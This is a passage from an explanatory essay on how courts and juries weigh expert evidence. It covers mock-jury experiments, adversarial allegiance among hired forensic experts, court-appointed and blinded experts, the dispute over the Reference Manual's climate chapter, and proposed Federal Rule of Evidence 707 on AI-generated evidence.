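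The effect on the experts' credibility was clearer. After deliberation, students who had heard about the flaws rated the stronger expert 5.1 out of 6 and the weaker one 3.5. Those who had heard only about credentials and fees rated them 4.8 and 4.4. Questions about method seem to have helped jurors tell the experts apart much more than questions about the person did. This suggests that lawyers waste an opportunity when they spend most of a cross-examination on fees.

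Salerno and colleagues also report that deliberation reliably improved individual verdicts only when students had heard about the flaws. However, average scores rose by about 1.2 points during deliberation in both conditions. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the better-supported verdict. The others sided with the weaker expert or could not agree within half an hour.

When students who favored the stronger expert spent more of their time discussing things like credentials, their juries were more likely to reach the better verdict. A juror who already understands why a study is better may mention the expert's credentials to persuade the others. A researcher who hears jurors discussing credentials in a filmed deliberation therefore can't assume that credentials are why they believe the expert.

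The lawyer in the experiment never attacked the stronger study's methods, which is an important gap because a lawyer in a real trial would criticize the opposing side's research even if it was good. The students may have recognized that the flaws were serious, or they might have marked down any study that a lawyer criticized in technical language. To find out, the researchers would have needed to add a plausible but weak attack on the sound study.

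### A second expert

Testimony from an opposing expert raises the same difficulty. The *Daubert* Court counted on opposing evidence to expose weak testimony, but this works only if the evidence makes jurors better at telling weak testimony from strong (sensitivity). If it makes them more sceptical of all expert testimony, they will also discount testimony they ought to believe. The invented figures below show the difference.

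| | Believe an expert with a sound study | Believe an expert with a flawed study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| Opposing expert produces sensitivity | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Opposing expert produces scepticism | 40% | 35% | 5 points |

To find out whether the opposing expert taught jurors to recognize bad science, a researcher has to test the sound study as well as the flawed one. A researcher who tested only the flawed study would see belief fall in both cases, from 60% to 25% or to 35%, and might assume that the expert had taught them this.

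In an experiment published in 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera had mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defense expert relied on research of either good or poor quality. In different versions, the prosecution called no expert, one who gave ordinary opposing testimony, or one who addressed the defense expert's methods.

The opposing expert made people more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at recognizing the flaws. They voted guilty more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether the defense expert's research was good or bad and whether or not the prosecution's expert discussed its methods. These results count against the third view of expert evidence, which depends on jurors learning from such disagreements.

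General scepticism about experts does more harm to the side that relies on them more. The plaintiffs in the acetaminophen litigation cannot win without experts, so the manufacturers would benefit from jurors who distrusted every expert. In Levett and Kovera's trial, the scepticism hurt the defendant, who relied on the original expert. A party may therefore gain from calling an expert to oppose the other side's, even when the other side's expert is right.

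Another mock trial, in which 155 people considered a sexual assault case, produced a more hopeful result. A forensic expert made invalid claims about hair comparison, and more people voted not guilty when a defense expert explained the limits of those claims. But the hair testimony was invalid in every version, so the experiment could not show whether people had understood the criticism or had simply become more sceptical.

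The two experiments may also differ because some flaws are easier to explain than others. A juror can easily see that an examiner cannot tie a hair to one person as confidently as he claims. It is harder to see why a confound undermines a study, especially when the juror is reading a transcript and another expert defends the study. Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* reports three studies of why the safeguard fails, and notes that training can help people judge research quality better. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reviews her decades of research and concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws only some of the time.

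### Instructions, notes and questions

A judge's instructions have the advantage of coming from someone with no side in the case, but they had no effect on verdicts in the hair experiment. Jurors may not understand them. Cooper and colleagues cite research from the 1970s in which some jurors failed to understand more than half of a judge's instructions on the law.

Instructions may work better if they include a specific fact. CSAFE, a US research center for forensic statistics, describes an experiment in which mock jurors read about either a fingerprint match or a voice match. Some then received general instructions, and others received instructions that included error rates. The error rates made jurors rely less on fingerprints, which they otherwise trusted more than voice comparison. The researchers thought such information might be most useful for methods that people already assume are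 very reliable. Jurors would show sensitivity to error rates more clearly if they discounted a method with a high rate more than one with a low rate.

Other reforms are meant to make jurors more active. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2005), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, used the mitochondrial DNA trial to test several of them. Some jurors could take notes. Others could also submit questions, use a checklist that guided them through the DNA evidence, or consult a notebook that included the expert's slides. The checklist and notebook appeared to improve comprehension a little, but there was less evidence that notes or questions did.

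Questions could still be valuable in a particular trial, because they reveal jurors' misunderstandings while the expert is there to correct them. A juror who asks whether the defendant's brother would have the same mitochondrial DNA has found an important limit of the evidence, and the other jurors hear the answer. Notes mainly help jurors remember what an expert said. Valerie Hans also recommends tutorials and letting jurors discuss the evidence during the trial. A tutorial on control groups and confounds might provide the training Levett had in mind, if the parties could agree on what it should teach.

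### Mock jurors and real juries

Defenders of juries can fairly object that most of the discouraging results come from simulated trials. Participants often read a few pages or watch for an hour, many never deliberate, and their verdicts have no legal consequences. Real jurors have days to absorb the evidence, and the opposing lawyer has months to prepare a challenge to it.

Not all of these differences favor real jurors, who also have to remember far more testimony, some of it tedious. Salerno's participants were university students, who probably find a description of an experiment easier to follow than most people do. Koehler and colleagues found that scientific testing mattered less to people in their more realistic simulation than to people online. More realistic studies might therefore make jurors look better or worse.

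Researchers who study real verdicts have trouble establishing which ones were correct. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in about 3,500 criminal trials how they would have decided, and found that judge and jury agreed about 78% of the time. They disagreed no more often when the judge considered the evidence difficult. This suggests that difficult evidence does not make juries behave erratically, but it doesn't show that jurors understand science, because judges can miss the same flaws.

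A convincing experiment would have to combine features that researchers have mostly tested separately. People called for jury duty would watch a full trial that included either sound or flawed research, then deliberate to a verdict. In some versions, the opposing lawyer or expert would criticize the research, whether it was sound or flawed. If criticism helped jurors tell sound research from flawed, it would widen the gap between verdicts in the two kinds of trial. If it only made them more sceptical, support for both kinds of research would fall and the gap would stay about the same.

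Such an experiment would be expensive because each jury produces only one verdict. Suppose 60% of juries find for a plaintiff with sound research and 40% find for one with flawed research. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 97 juries of each kind, or nearly 1,200 people with six on each jury. Testing whether an opposing expert changes the difference would take considerably more juries, and Salerno and colleagues had only 32.

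Films of real juries' deliberations could help show whether mock juries behave like real ones. Scientists could grade the experts' methods, as they could in a study of judges' rulings, and other researchers could then check whether the juries had noticed the same faults. A sample of 50 civil trials might include only a few serious scientific disputes, so more courts would have to let researchers film their juries, as Arizona's did.

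## Does it matter who hires the expert?

Jurors who can't tell a sound study from a flawed one can still ask who paid for it. Hired experts often divide, sometimes sharply, according to which side hired them. In asbestos lawsuits, radiologists working for plaintiffs' lawyers reported abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while a second group reported them 4.5% of the time. Although the researchers who made this comparison called the second group independent, Robertson and Yokum (2012) note in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* that defense lawyers had commissioned the research. The figures therefore compare the plaintiffs' experts with the defense's.

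Such a gap has two possible causes. Lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them, as in the example of the 100 specialists. Or experts who start out neutral may come to favor the client once hired, which psychologists call *adversarial allegiance*. The remedy depends on the cause. If courts picked experts at random, lawyers could no longer choose them for their opinions, but an expert could still come to favor one side if she knew it was paying her.

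You can't tell from trial records alone whether opposing experts differ because lawyers choose experts who already favor their side or because experts shift toward the side that hires them. Suppose half of the available psychologists would score a certain offender at 21 on a 40-point psychopathy scale, and the other half would score him at 27. If defense lawyers hire only from the first half and prosecutors only from the second, the two sides will differ by six points even though nobody has changed a score. The difference would be the same if every psychologist would privately score him at 24 but moved three points toward whichever side was paying.

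A researcher could tell these situations apart by assigning the psychologists to sides with a coin toss. Each side would then get about as many low scorers as high scorers, so on average the six-point gap would disappear in the first situation but remain in the second.

### The same four files

Daniel Murrie and colleagues first studied scores from 23 sexual violence trials in Texas on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the most widely used measure of psychopathy. Prosecution experts gave much higher scores than defense experts (Short, 2024, *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*). But the lawyers had chosen these experts, so the difference could arise because experts favored the side that hired them or because lawyers picked experts who already tended to give the scores they wanted.

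In their next study, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned experts to a side. They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on risk assessment in exchange for some paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The experts believed the consulting was real, but it was part of the study. Of these experts, 108 reviewed the same offender files, some thinking they worked for the prosecution and the others for the defense.

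Each expert earned $400 a day and met briefly with a man posing as the lawyer on the case. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that, as a prosecutor, he said the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. As a defense lawyer, he said that not every sex offender posed a high risk. In both roles he hinted at more work if the consultation went well. The researchers discarded the data from four experts who became suspicious.

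The experts scored four offenders on two instruments. For the PCL-R, an evaluator has to judge traits such as glibness and superficial charm. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk that a male sex offender will reoffend, relies mostly on recorded facts such as his age and previous offenses. The researchers measured the gap between the two sides with a standard effect size:

d = (average prosecution score − average defense score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

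The table gives the effect sizes that Short reports. The last column converts each one into the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert would, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With no allegiance, that chance would be 50%.

| Instrument | Effect size (d) | Chance that the prosecution expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|
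| PCL-R (statistically significant differences) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |

Short says that none of the Static-99R results reached statistical significance, while RSOL Wisconsin says that the difference was significant for one of the four offenders. RSOL Wisconsin looks right, because with about 100 experts an effect of 0.42 just passes the usual threshold for significance.

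The experts had more room to favor the side that hired them when scoring the PCL-R because it requires more judgment, as Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* points out. A few points can matter in court because evaluators usually treat a score of 30 or more as a sign of danger, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

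This is strong evidence that hiring an expert can change the expert's opinion, since the files were identical and neither side had picked its experts. But it doesn't show that every expert was influenced, because large changes in a minority of experts' scores could produce the average gap. It also doesn't show which side's scores changed, because the researchers compared prosecution experts with defense experts and had no group without a client. One side may have scored the offenders just as it would have for a court.

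The effect size was 1.03 in the Texas trials and at most 0.85 in the experiment, but this is not reliable evidence that drift explains most of the real-world gap and selection little of it. Experts in real cases gather some of their own information and spend far longer with the lawyers, so they may drift more than the experts in the experiment did. They may also score the same offender differently because they have learned different things about him.

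Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that experts knew about allegiance in general but often did not see their own vulnerability to it. When Murrie asked who was most at risk, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts. An expert who swears under cross-examination that the fee made no difference may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

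### Experts who choose their side

Selection can occur alongside drift, and experts can do some of the selecting themselves. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) measured forensic psychologists' support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9 and asked whether they would evaluate a capital defendant for the prosecution, the defense or the court. Her analysis covers 206 psychologists in places that had capital punishment.

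| Would accept capital cases from | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 140 | 3.33 |
| Nobody | 42 | 2.69 |
| The defense, or the defense and the court | 18 | 2.04 |
| The court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| The prosecution, or the prosecution and the court | 0 | – |

The experts most strongly opposed to the death penalty tended to refuse work for the prosecution or to avoid capital cases altogether. No experts showed a similar preference for the prosecution. Neal suggests that experts' choices about which cases to take may partly explain why their opinions in court favor the side that hired them, and that lawyers' influence could then push an expert who already leans one way even further.

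By itself, this filtering seems weak. The 158 psychologists who would work for the defense had an average score of about 3.18, and the 140 who would work for the prosecution averaged 3.33. Lawyers don't hire at random, but if they did, the two sides' experts would hold nearly the same views. Scores among the 140 who would work for anyone ranged from 1.00 to 6.33, so a lawyer who knows the field can find a sympathetic expert even among people who turn nobody away. The survey measured attitudes and willingness, but not how far those attitudes would alter an evaluation.

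### Mixed results from later experiments

Researchers have since looked for allegiance in other kinds of expert work. In a 2016 experiment by Bradley McAuliff and a colleague, 25 experts read a police interview with a child who might have been the victim of a crime. Those on the prosecution side made a larger share of statements that helped the prosecution (d = 0.84). Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* reports that the researchers thought allegiance was more likely when the evidence was not blatantly flawed. That would be unfortunate, because a jury most needs a trustworthy expert when the evidence is hard to interpret. But the sample was very small, with 25 people divided among four conditions.

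A larger experiment found less evidence that who hires the expert matters. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess whether a witness's statement is credible. The participants read a summary of a child abuse case on behalf of the defense, the court or a lawyer supporting the prosecution. Their credibility ratings did not differ significantly by client. However, those working for the defense put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the child's statement than those on the prosecution side did.

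Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments on witness statements. Letters from opposing lawyers shifted people's assessments in one set, but similar letters did not in the other. Perhaps allegiance depends on the strength of the relationship. Murrie's experts met a lawyer, earned $400 a day and had reason to hope for more work, whereas Otzipka and Volbert paid participants with a voucher worth €5 or €7. Many of these participants were students with no practice to protect.

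The results on preventing drift are discouraging. Otzipka and Volbert asked half their participants to list the competing explanations in a grid and mark how well each piece of evidence fitted each one, but this made no significant difference. Short tested the remedy English courts rely on, reminding experts of their duty to be impartial. This did not reduce allegiance either, but only 38 people took part, so Short could easily have missed a modest benefit.

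The smaller gap on the Static-99R suggests that a more structured instrument would be a better remedy, but an expert who can't do much to change a score can still choose how to explain it. To interpret a score, a judge needs to know how often men with that score reoffend, and that rate depends on which group of past offenders the expert uses for comparison. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators in which those who usually worked for the defense were more likely to favor the reporting practices that conveyed the lowest risk. Working for the defense may have changed how they reported scores, or the defense may have hired them because they already reported scores that way.

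### Does a neutral expert inform the decision or make it?

An expert who works for the court has no client whose side they might come to favor. The worry is that a judge or jury will adopt whatever that expert says, letting a witness decide the case.

*Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging 1993), a survey for the Federal Judicial Center, provides the most detailed evidence. Cecil and Willging wrote to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, about half of them just once, though 87% of those who answered the question thought such an expert could help in some types of case. When 81 judges were asked why appointments were so rare, 50 described them as an extraordinary step and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system. Some also had trouble getting the parties to pay.

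The judges who did appoint an expert had usually lost confidence in the evidence the parties were giving them. Of the 45 who had appointed an expert once, 27 described cases in which both sides had experts, who often contradicted each other on almost everything. In another 13 cases, at least one side had offered no expert, typically because it couldn't afford one.

One judge had to decide whether a planned school for children with disabilities would stand on an earthquake fault. He thought leading experts on both sides had become advocates. He could have ruled against the plaintiffs for failing to meet their burden of proof, but the defendants had denied them access to tests that might have settled the question. Instead, he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge let construction go ahead. This expert clearly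 informed the decision, because he helped produce evidence the judge could use.

Cecil and Willging asked whether the court had resolved the disputed issue in line with the expert's advice. Of 58 judges who answered, 51 said yes, including judges in seven jury trials. Two said no, and both had decided on legal grounds that did not depend on the technical question. The other five said either that they had combined the expert's advice with other information or that the expert had given none.

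Some judges thought jurors had relied heavily on the neutral expert. In one case, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers who blamed their injuries on working conditions, and the jury followed his finding on each, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the company. In a series of asbestos cases, juries agreed with the court's expert 13 times out of 16.

These figures could reflect deference, but a court that weighed the evidence properly could also produce them. Suppose the parties' experts cancel each other out, leaving a judge at even odds, and she thinks the court's expert is right 60% of the time. That is enough to decide a civil case, so her rulings should always match his advice, even though she trusts him only slightly more than a coin toss. Judges in the survey mostly appointed experts in this situation or when they had no credible expert evidence. Cecil and Willging similarly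 observe that any other result would raise doubts about whether the court had needed the expert.

The court and the expert can also agree often because both are usually right. If each independently answered a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, they would agree in about 90% of cases. And 21 of the 51 judges volunteered that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the most important one.

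A researcher looking for undue deference would have to examine what courts do when the neutral expert is wrong. If a court follows bad advice as readily as good advice, the expert is making the decision. The survey can't show whether this happens because nobody checked the experts' answers, but it does give some reasons for concern. None of the judges described a vigorous cross-examination of the court's expert, and judges often found experts through personal and professional acquaintances. One called his appointee "probably the most wonderful man I ever met", and a judge who thinks that of a witness may not look hard for his mistakes.

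But in a 1991 study by Nancy Brekke and colleagues, cited by Cecil and Willging, mock jurors gave a court-appointed expert's testimony no more weight than the same kind of testimony from a party's expert. The two findings are compatible. Neutral experts' influence may seem overwhelming in real trials because the other evidence is so evenly balanced, while jurors in an experiment may care more about what an expert says than about who appointed him.

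Courts also defer to experts who are not neutral. In a 2015 survey that Short describes, 75 Canadian judges read parts of a court transcript that included an expert's assessment of an offender's risk, and 77% accepted the expert's opinion without disagreement. A court that avoids neutral experts to protect its own judgment may still defer to one hired by a party.

### Experts who don't know who is asking

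In *Blind expertise*, the law professor Christopher Robertson agrees that party-chosen experts mislead courts, but thinks critics of court appointment have legitimate concerns about accuracy. He suggests a way to remove the client's influence while leaving the parties in charge. A lawyer who wants an opinion goes to an intermediary, who selects a qualified expert and pays for a review of the case. The expert does not know which side asked. If the opinion helps, the lawyer can reveal who the client is and call the expert to testify; otherwise, the lawyer can end the relationship.

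The procedure addresses both causes of partisan testimony, at least at the start. An expert can't drift toward the client's side without knowing which side that is, and the lawyer can't pick someone known to be sympathetic. The expert learns who the client is before trial and could drift while preparing to testify, but the original opinion would be on record. The intermediary would also have to make sure the file didn't reveal the client, as it might if it contained only documents that helped one side.

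A lawyer could still keep asking for blinded opinions until one was favorable. Suppose only 20% of qualified experts would support the client. One request would produce a favorable opinion 20% of the time, but five would produce at least one 67% of the time, and ten would do so 89% of the time. According to *“Blinding” Expert Witnesses*, a page from the Expert Institute, a company that supplies experts, lawyers would have to disclose how many blinded experts they had consulted. Blinding would be much less useful without this requirement, which resembles Posner's rule against witness shopping.

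Robertson and Yokum tested whether jurors would find blinded experts more persuasive. They showed 275 mock jurors from across the United States an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with a medical expert on each side. In some versions, one of the experts was blinded. When neither was, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called him. With a 46% baseline, about 63% of jurors would find negligence if the plaintiff had the blinded expert, and about 30% if the defendant did. Damages also rose or fell by more than $100,000.

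A litigant with a good case therefore has a reason to use a blinded expert even if no court requires it. But the experiment measured how persuasive blinded experts were, not how accurate. Robertson and Yokum had written negligent care into the trial, so a blinded defense expert moved jurors away from the right answer. Outside the laboratory, blinding would improve verdicts only if blinded experts were right more often than ordinary ones. The experiment did not test whether they are, but Murrie's results suggest that they should be, since blinding would remove at least the influence of knowing the client.

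Later experiments, in *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, had mixed results. Civil juries found blinded experts more credible during deliberation, but jurors' values and other facts in the case still mattered. In a criminal trial, a blinded expert for the defense made a not-guilty verdict more likely, but a blinded expert for the prosecution gave no similar advantage. Perhaps the high standard of proof makes it easier for one trusted expert to raise a doubt than to remove every doubt.

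### Who certifies that a source is neutral?

Blinding requires an honest intermediary, and court appointment requires a judge who can recognize an impartial expert. Judges also need impartial sources, and US federal judges have had one since 1994 in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Second Circuit used for its list of the Bradford Hill criteria. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine released the fourth edition on December 31, 2025. It included new chapters on artificial intelligence and climate science, and a foreword by Justice Elena Kagan (Dechert, *New Manual On Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap For Courts*, 2026).

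The climate chapter covered attribution science, which estimates how much climate change contributed to particular events and harms, and sometimes traces that contribution to particular emitters. Cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies rely on this research. Republicans in Congress and Republican state attorneys general objected that the chapter was biased, and the Federal Judicial Center removed it on February 6, 2026. The National Academies initially kept it in their online edition.

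The main complaint concerned Michael Burger, who directs a climate law center at Columbia University and is also a lawyer with Sher Edling, the firm representing most of the cities and counties in these lawsuits. The chapter's named authors, Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, were his colleagues at the center. In *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges*, the political scientist Roger Pielke accused them of concealing Burger's role as an author. He calculated that more than 40% of the text in the extreme weather sections came from a 2020 article that Burger led, either word for word or lightly reworded.

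That overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Wentz and Horton co-wrote the 2020 article, cited it in a footnote, and may have been reusing their own words. The emails in a staff report that the House Judiciary Committee released in late September are more damaging. Pielke's *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* recounts that the Academies first invited Burger to write the chapter and suggested that he base it on the article. In March 2023 the Federal Judicial Center asked him not to be an author because of his work on the lawsuits. He agreed, but told colleagues that he would keep contributing "behind the scenes". Wentz told the *Wall Street Journal* that Burger wrote none of the text.

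Critics also object to the chapter's content. *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (2026), a forensic accountant's article in the National Law Review, argued that the chapter presents contested models as settled and plays down their uncertainty, which Rule 702 would not let a witness do. It added that one of the chapter's reviewers had testified for plaintiffs in climate cases.

The chapter's defenders answer that it went through the same demanding review as the rest of the manual. Brenda Eskenazi, who co-wrote the chapter on epidemiology, stressed that each chapter had gone through extensive anonymous review and objected to politicians overruling it. People who wrote other chapters signed an open letter calling the attorneys general's campaign a political attack on careful scientific work. Wentz and Horton published a ten-page defense, and Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation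 into why the Federal Judicial Center had dropped the chapter.

Both sides have a point, partly because they are arguing about different things. Burger's conflict of interest does not show that any sentence in the chapter is false, and the specialists who reviewed it could have caught mistakes whoever wrote them. But judges read the manual because they can't check the science themselves, so an author's stake in the outcome is a good reason for caution. That stake matters even more in a reference work than in testimony, because the parties can't cross-examine whoever wrote it. Elected officials who want a chapter removed may also have a stake, so their objections are no better than Burger's conflict as a guide to whether the science is sound.

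The dispute spread to the Academies' wider work in the summer. Days after they published a separate report on attribution science, President Trump called for a review of the Academies by the federal officials who can bar organizations from government contracts, according to Kohli in *Climate Attribution, Which Was Specifically Developed to Support Litigation, Continues to Face An Uphill Battle*, a post from the industry-backed group Energy In Depth.

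On August 7 the Academies withdrew the chapter too, pending an independent review. In *An Old Climate Lawyers' Legacy*, an opinion piece critical of the chapter, Heins reports that the reviewers will examine whether the Academies' procedures were adequate to manage bias and conflicts of interest. They will not assess the climate science, so judges may learn how the chapter came about but not whether they can rely on it. Neil Shubin, the Academies' new president, has said that the chapter went through a different process from their ordinary reports. As of early October 2026 the Academies had not published the review, and neither publisher was offering judges the climate chapter.

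## When the expert is a machine

Software may not be the neutral expert that courts have trouble finding. It has no incentive to please a client or earn a fee, but companies sell it, and police and lawyers choose when to use it. Suppose a detective enters a picture from a security camera into a facial recognition program, which searches a database of photographs and identifies the defendant as the robber. If a human expert had compared the faces, the defendant's lawyer could ask her which features persuaded her and how often she had been wrong on practice pairs. The lawyer can't cross-examine the program, and the detective may know only how to operate it.

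Furman (2026) chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules. In its *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, he warns that an AI system's unreliability may also be buried in the program, where it is hard to find. The developers may have trained the system on unrepresentative data, or someone may be using it for a purpose they never intended. The rule against hearsay, which excludes many statements by people who do not testify, probably does not apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and a program cannot be cross-examined.

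Even an accurate program can mislead a jury. Suppose it wrongly matches photographs of two different people only once in 10,000 comparisons. If the database holds 50,000 photographs and the robber's is not among them, a search will produce five false matches on average. The seller could truthfully claim an accuracy of 99.99%, and jurors might take this as the chance that the defendant is the robber, much as some mock jurors misread the mitochondrial DNA match. The detective probably couldn't correct this mistake, though an expert could.

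In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), Gatlin sued over his arrest and jailing by St. Louis police, which he blamed largely on a mistaken facial recognition match. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, summarizes the case in a 2026 memo to the committee. The match came from a database mostly of people of color who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in the software. A program that searches such a database can only pick out people who are in it. The federal court let Gatlin sue the department for failing to train its officers. It did not rule on whether the software was reliable, and at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

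### Evidence without an expert

If an expert relies on a program, Rule 702 applies to her testimony, and the judge has to consider whether the program is reliable. It is less clear that Rule 702 applies when a detective simply presents the program's printout, or when a party offers the printout with a written certificate and no witness. The judge might then ask only whether the evidence is authentic. A party can show this with evidence that the process "produces an accurate result". It needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the process does, which is a lower standard than Rule 702's.

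*United States v. Gafford*, a 2025 federal appeal in a case about stolen mail, shows how little a court may require before admitting a machine's evidence. A woman whose mail had not arrived sent an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother by post as a test, and it reached him. She then mailed one to her own home and tracked it to Gafford's residence. Gafford objected that she could not explain how the device worked, but the appeals court held that her testimony was a sufficient foundation for the AirTag evidence.

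That seems sensible for an AirTag, whose mistakes are easy for ordinary users to notice. But she tested it only once, and a device that gave the wrong location 30% of the time would pass that test 70% of the time. Capra thinks her testimony was enough only because the standard was so low.

In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a New York drug trafficking case, a trial judge also treated the question as one of authenticity but demanded more proof. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted, with a certificate that described their origin only in general terms. The defense claimed that the police had probably used AI to create the spreadsheets. The judge ruled them inadmissible unless the government offered more evidence of their accuracy. Capra notes that the judge was arguably wrong to treat a question of reliability as one of authenticity, but that no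 federal rule requires all evidence to be reliable.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee began studying AI evidence in 2023. It drafted a new Rule 707 because it did not want to add a section on machines to Rule 702, a general rule that had just been amended. The version published for comment in August 2025 had two sentences. The first applied Rule 702's reliability conditions to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if those conditions would have applied to a witness giving the same conclusion. The second exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

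The committee held hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that arrived by the February deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

In May the committee considered three redrafts. One always required an expert to establish that the evidence was admissible. Another also required an expert at trial, which would have made the new rule almost redundant, since Rule 702 already covers experts who testify. Members preferred a third version:

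- The proponent must show that the evidence will help the trier of fact and meets the same reliability tests as expert testimony.
- The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Only "in exceptional circumstances" may the judge rely on other proof.
- The proponent must give the other side reasonable notice.
- The rule does not cover facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

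This draft covers "artificial intelligence," as defined in a 2020 federal statute, instead of everything a machine generates. It drops the exemption for simple instruments.

A draft note explains what judges should consider. In the robbery case, a judge would ask whether the developers had trained the program on faces like the defendant's, and whether anyone had tested it on pictures as poor as the security camera's. She would also ask whether independent researchers had evaluated it, whether somebody could repeat the search and get the same result, and whether the defense had received the kind of information it would get about a human expert's opinion.

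The draft would still let the jury see the match without hearing from an expert. The prosecution might provide an expert at the admissibility hearing and then call only the detective at trial. The note says this makes the evidence harder to attack, and suggests that judges warn jurors that machines make mistakes. If the results of the experiment on fingerprint evidence also apply here, a warning that included the program's error rate would work better.

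### Can testing replace an explanation?

When nobody can explain how an AI system reached its answer, the draft note advises judges to exclude the evidence in most cases. But it allows the proponent to overcome the problem if an expert describes how the system was trained and shows that it rarely makes mistakes, for example with *validation studies*, in which researchers test the system on cases with known answers.

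Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, who had earlier compared *Frye* and *Daubert*, opposed this kind of substitution in a 2024 article that Capra's memo excerpts. They argued that *Daubert* tells judges to assess a method, not only its results. If an expert cannot trace how a system got from its data to its conclusion, the judge faces the kind of analytical gap that the Supreme Court refused to accept in *Joiner*. Jurs and DeVito would therefore exclude evidence from many neural networks, whose internal calculations are hard to interpret, even when an expert testifies about them.

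"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a system that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but was actually detecting snow, which was common in the pictures of wolves. Suppose 95% of the wolf pictures have snow and 95% of the husky pictures do not. A system that looks only for snow will be right about 95% of similar pictures, but wrong about every wolf on grass. In the same way, a defendant whose case differs from the test cases could be convicted on mistaken evidence from a system with a low error rate.

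Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney took the other side in a 2025 article, also excerpted by Capra. They thought satisfactory independent testing could justify admitting evidence from a system nobody fully understands, since *Daubert* mentions testing and error rates. They borrowed a question from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who asked whether you would rather fly in an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in a well-maintained one that has completed 100 flights without trouble.

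Most people would choose the second, but 100 flights is not many. An aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing on each flight would still complete 100 flights about 13% of the time. Similarly, a court would need to know how many cases a validation study included as well as how many errors it found.

Testing still seems a better basis for trust than explanation alone. Experts can give plausible explanations of methods that do not work, as fire investigators did for decades. Software also has an advantage over many human experts on Goldman's account, because researchers can establish its track record by giving it thousands of problems with known answers.

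The husky example shows that tests have to resemble the case in court, and that choosing them takes some understanding of the system. A researcher who suspects that the system relies on snow will test it on huskies in a field, which may never occur to someone who has no idea what it relies on. This gives the committee good reason to want an expert who can explain the training and the tests, even if she can't explain an individual answer. Courts already accept something similar from experts whose skill comes from experience, although those experts must also explain why their experience leads to a reliable conclusion.

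Generative AI poses a more basic problem. Feigenson and Carney found no published tests of it that would satisfy *Daubert*. Developers test their own systems, but outsiders often cannot examine the code. Until somebody measures how often such a system is wrong on the kind of question before the court, a court cannot rely on its performance in place of an explanation.

### Objections to the rule

The US Department of Justice would prefer not to have Rule 707. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represented it at the May meeting, said that parties offering AI evidence without an expert was a problem people anticipated but had not yet seen in court. She thought judges could already require an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence.

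Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that uses those contents to infer relationships between people. Copying the phone may need no expert, but the AI tool does an analyst's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor who helped develop the rule, said that under current law a judge could admit such an analysis through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

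The small number of reported rulings does not settle whether there is a problem. Most criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and a defense lawyer who doesn't know that an AI tool produced a chart has no reason to object to it. But Rule 707 would govern evidence at trial, so it would not prevent earlier harms such as Gatlin's arrest.

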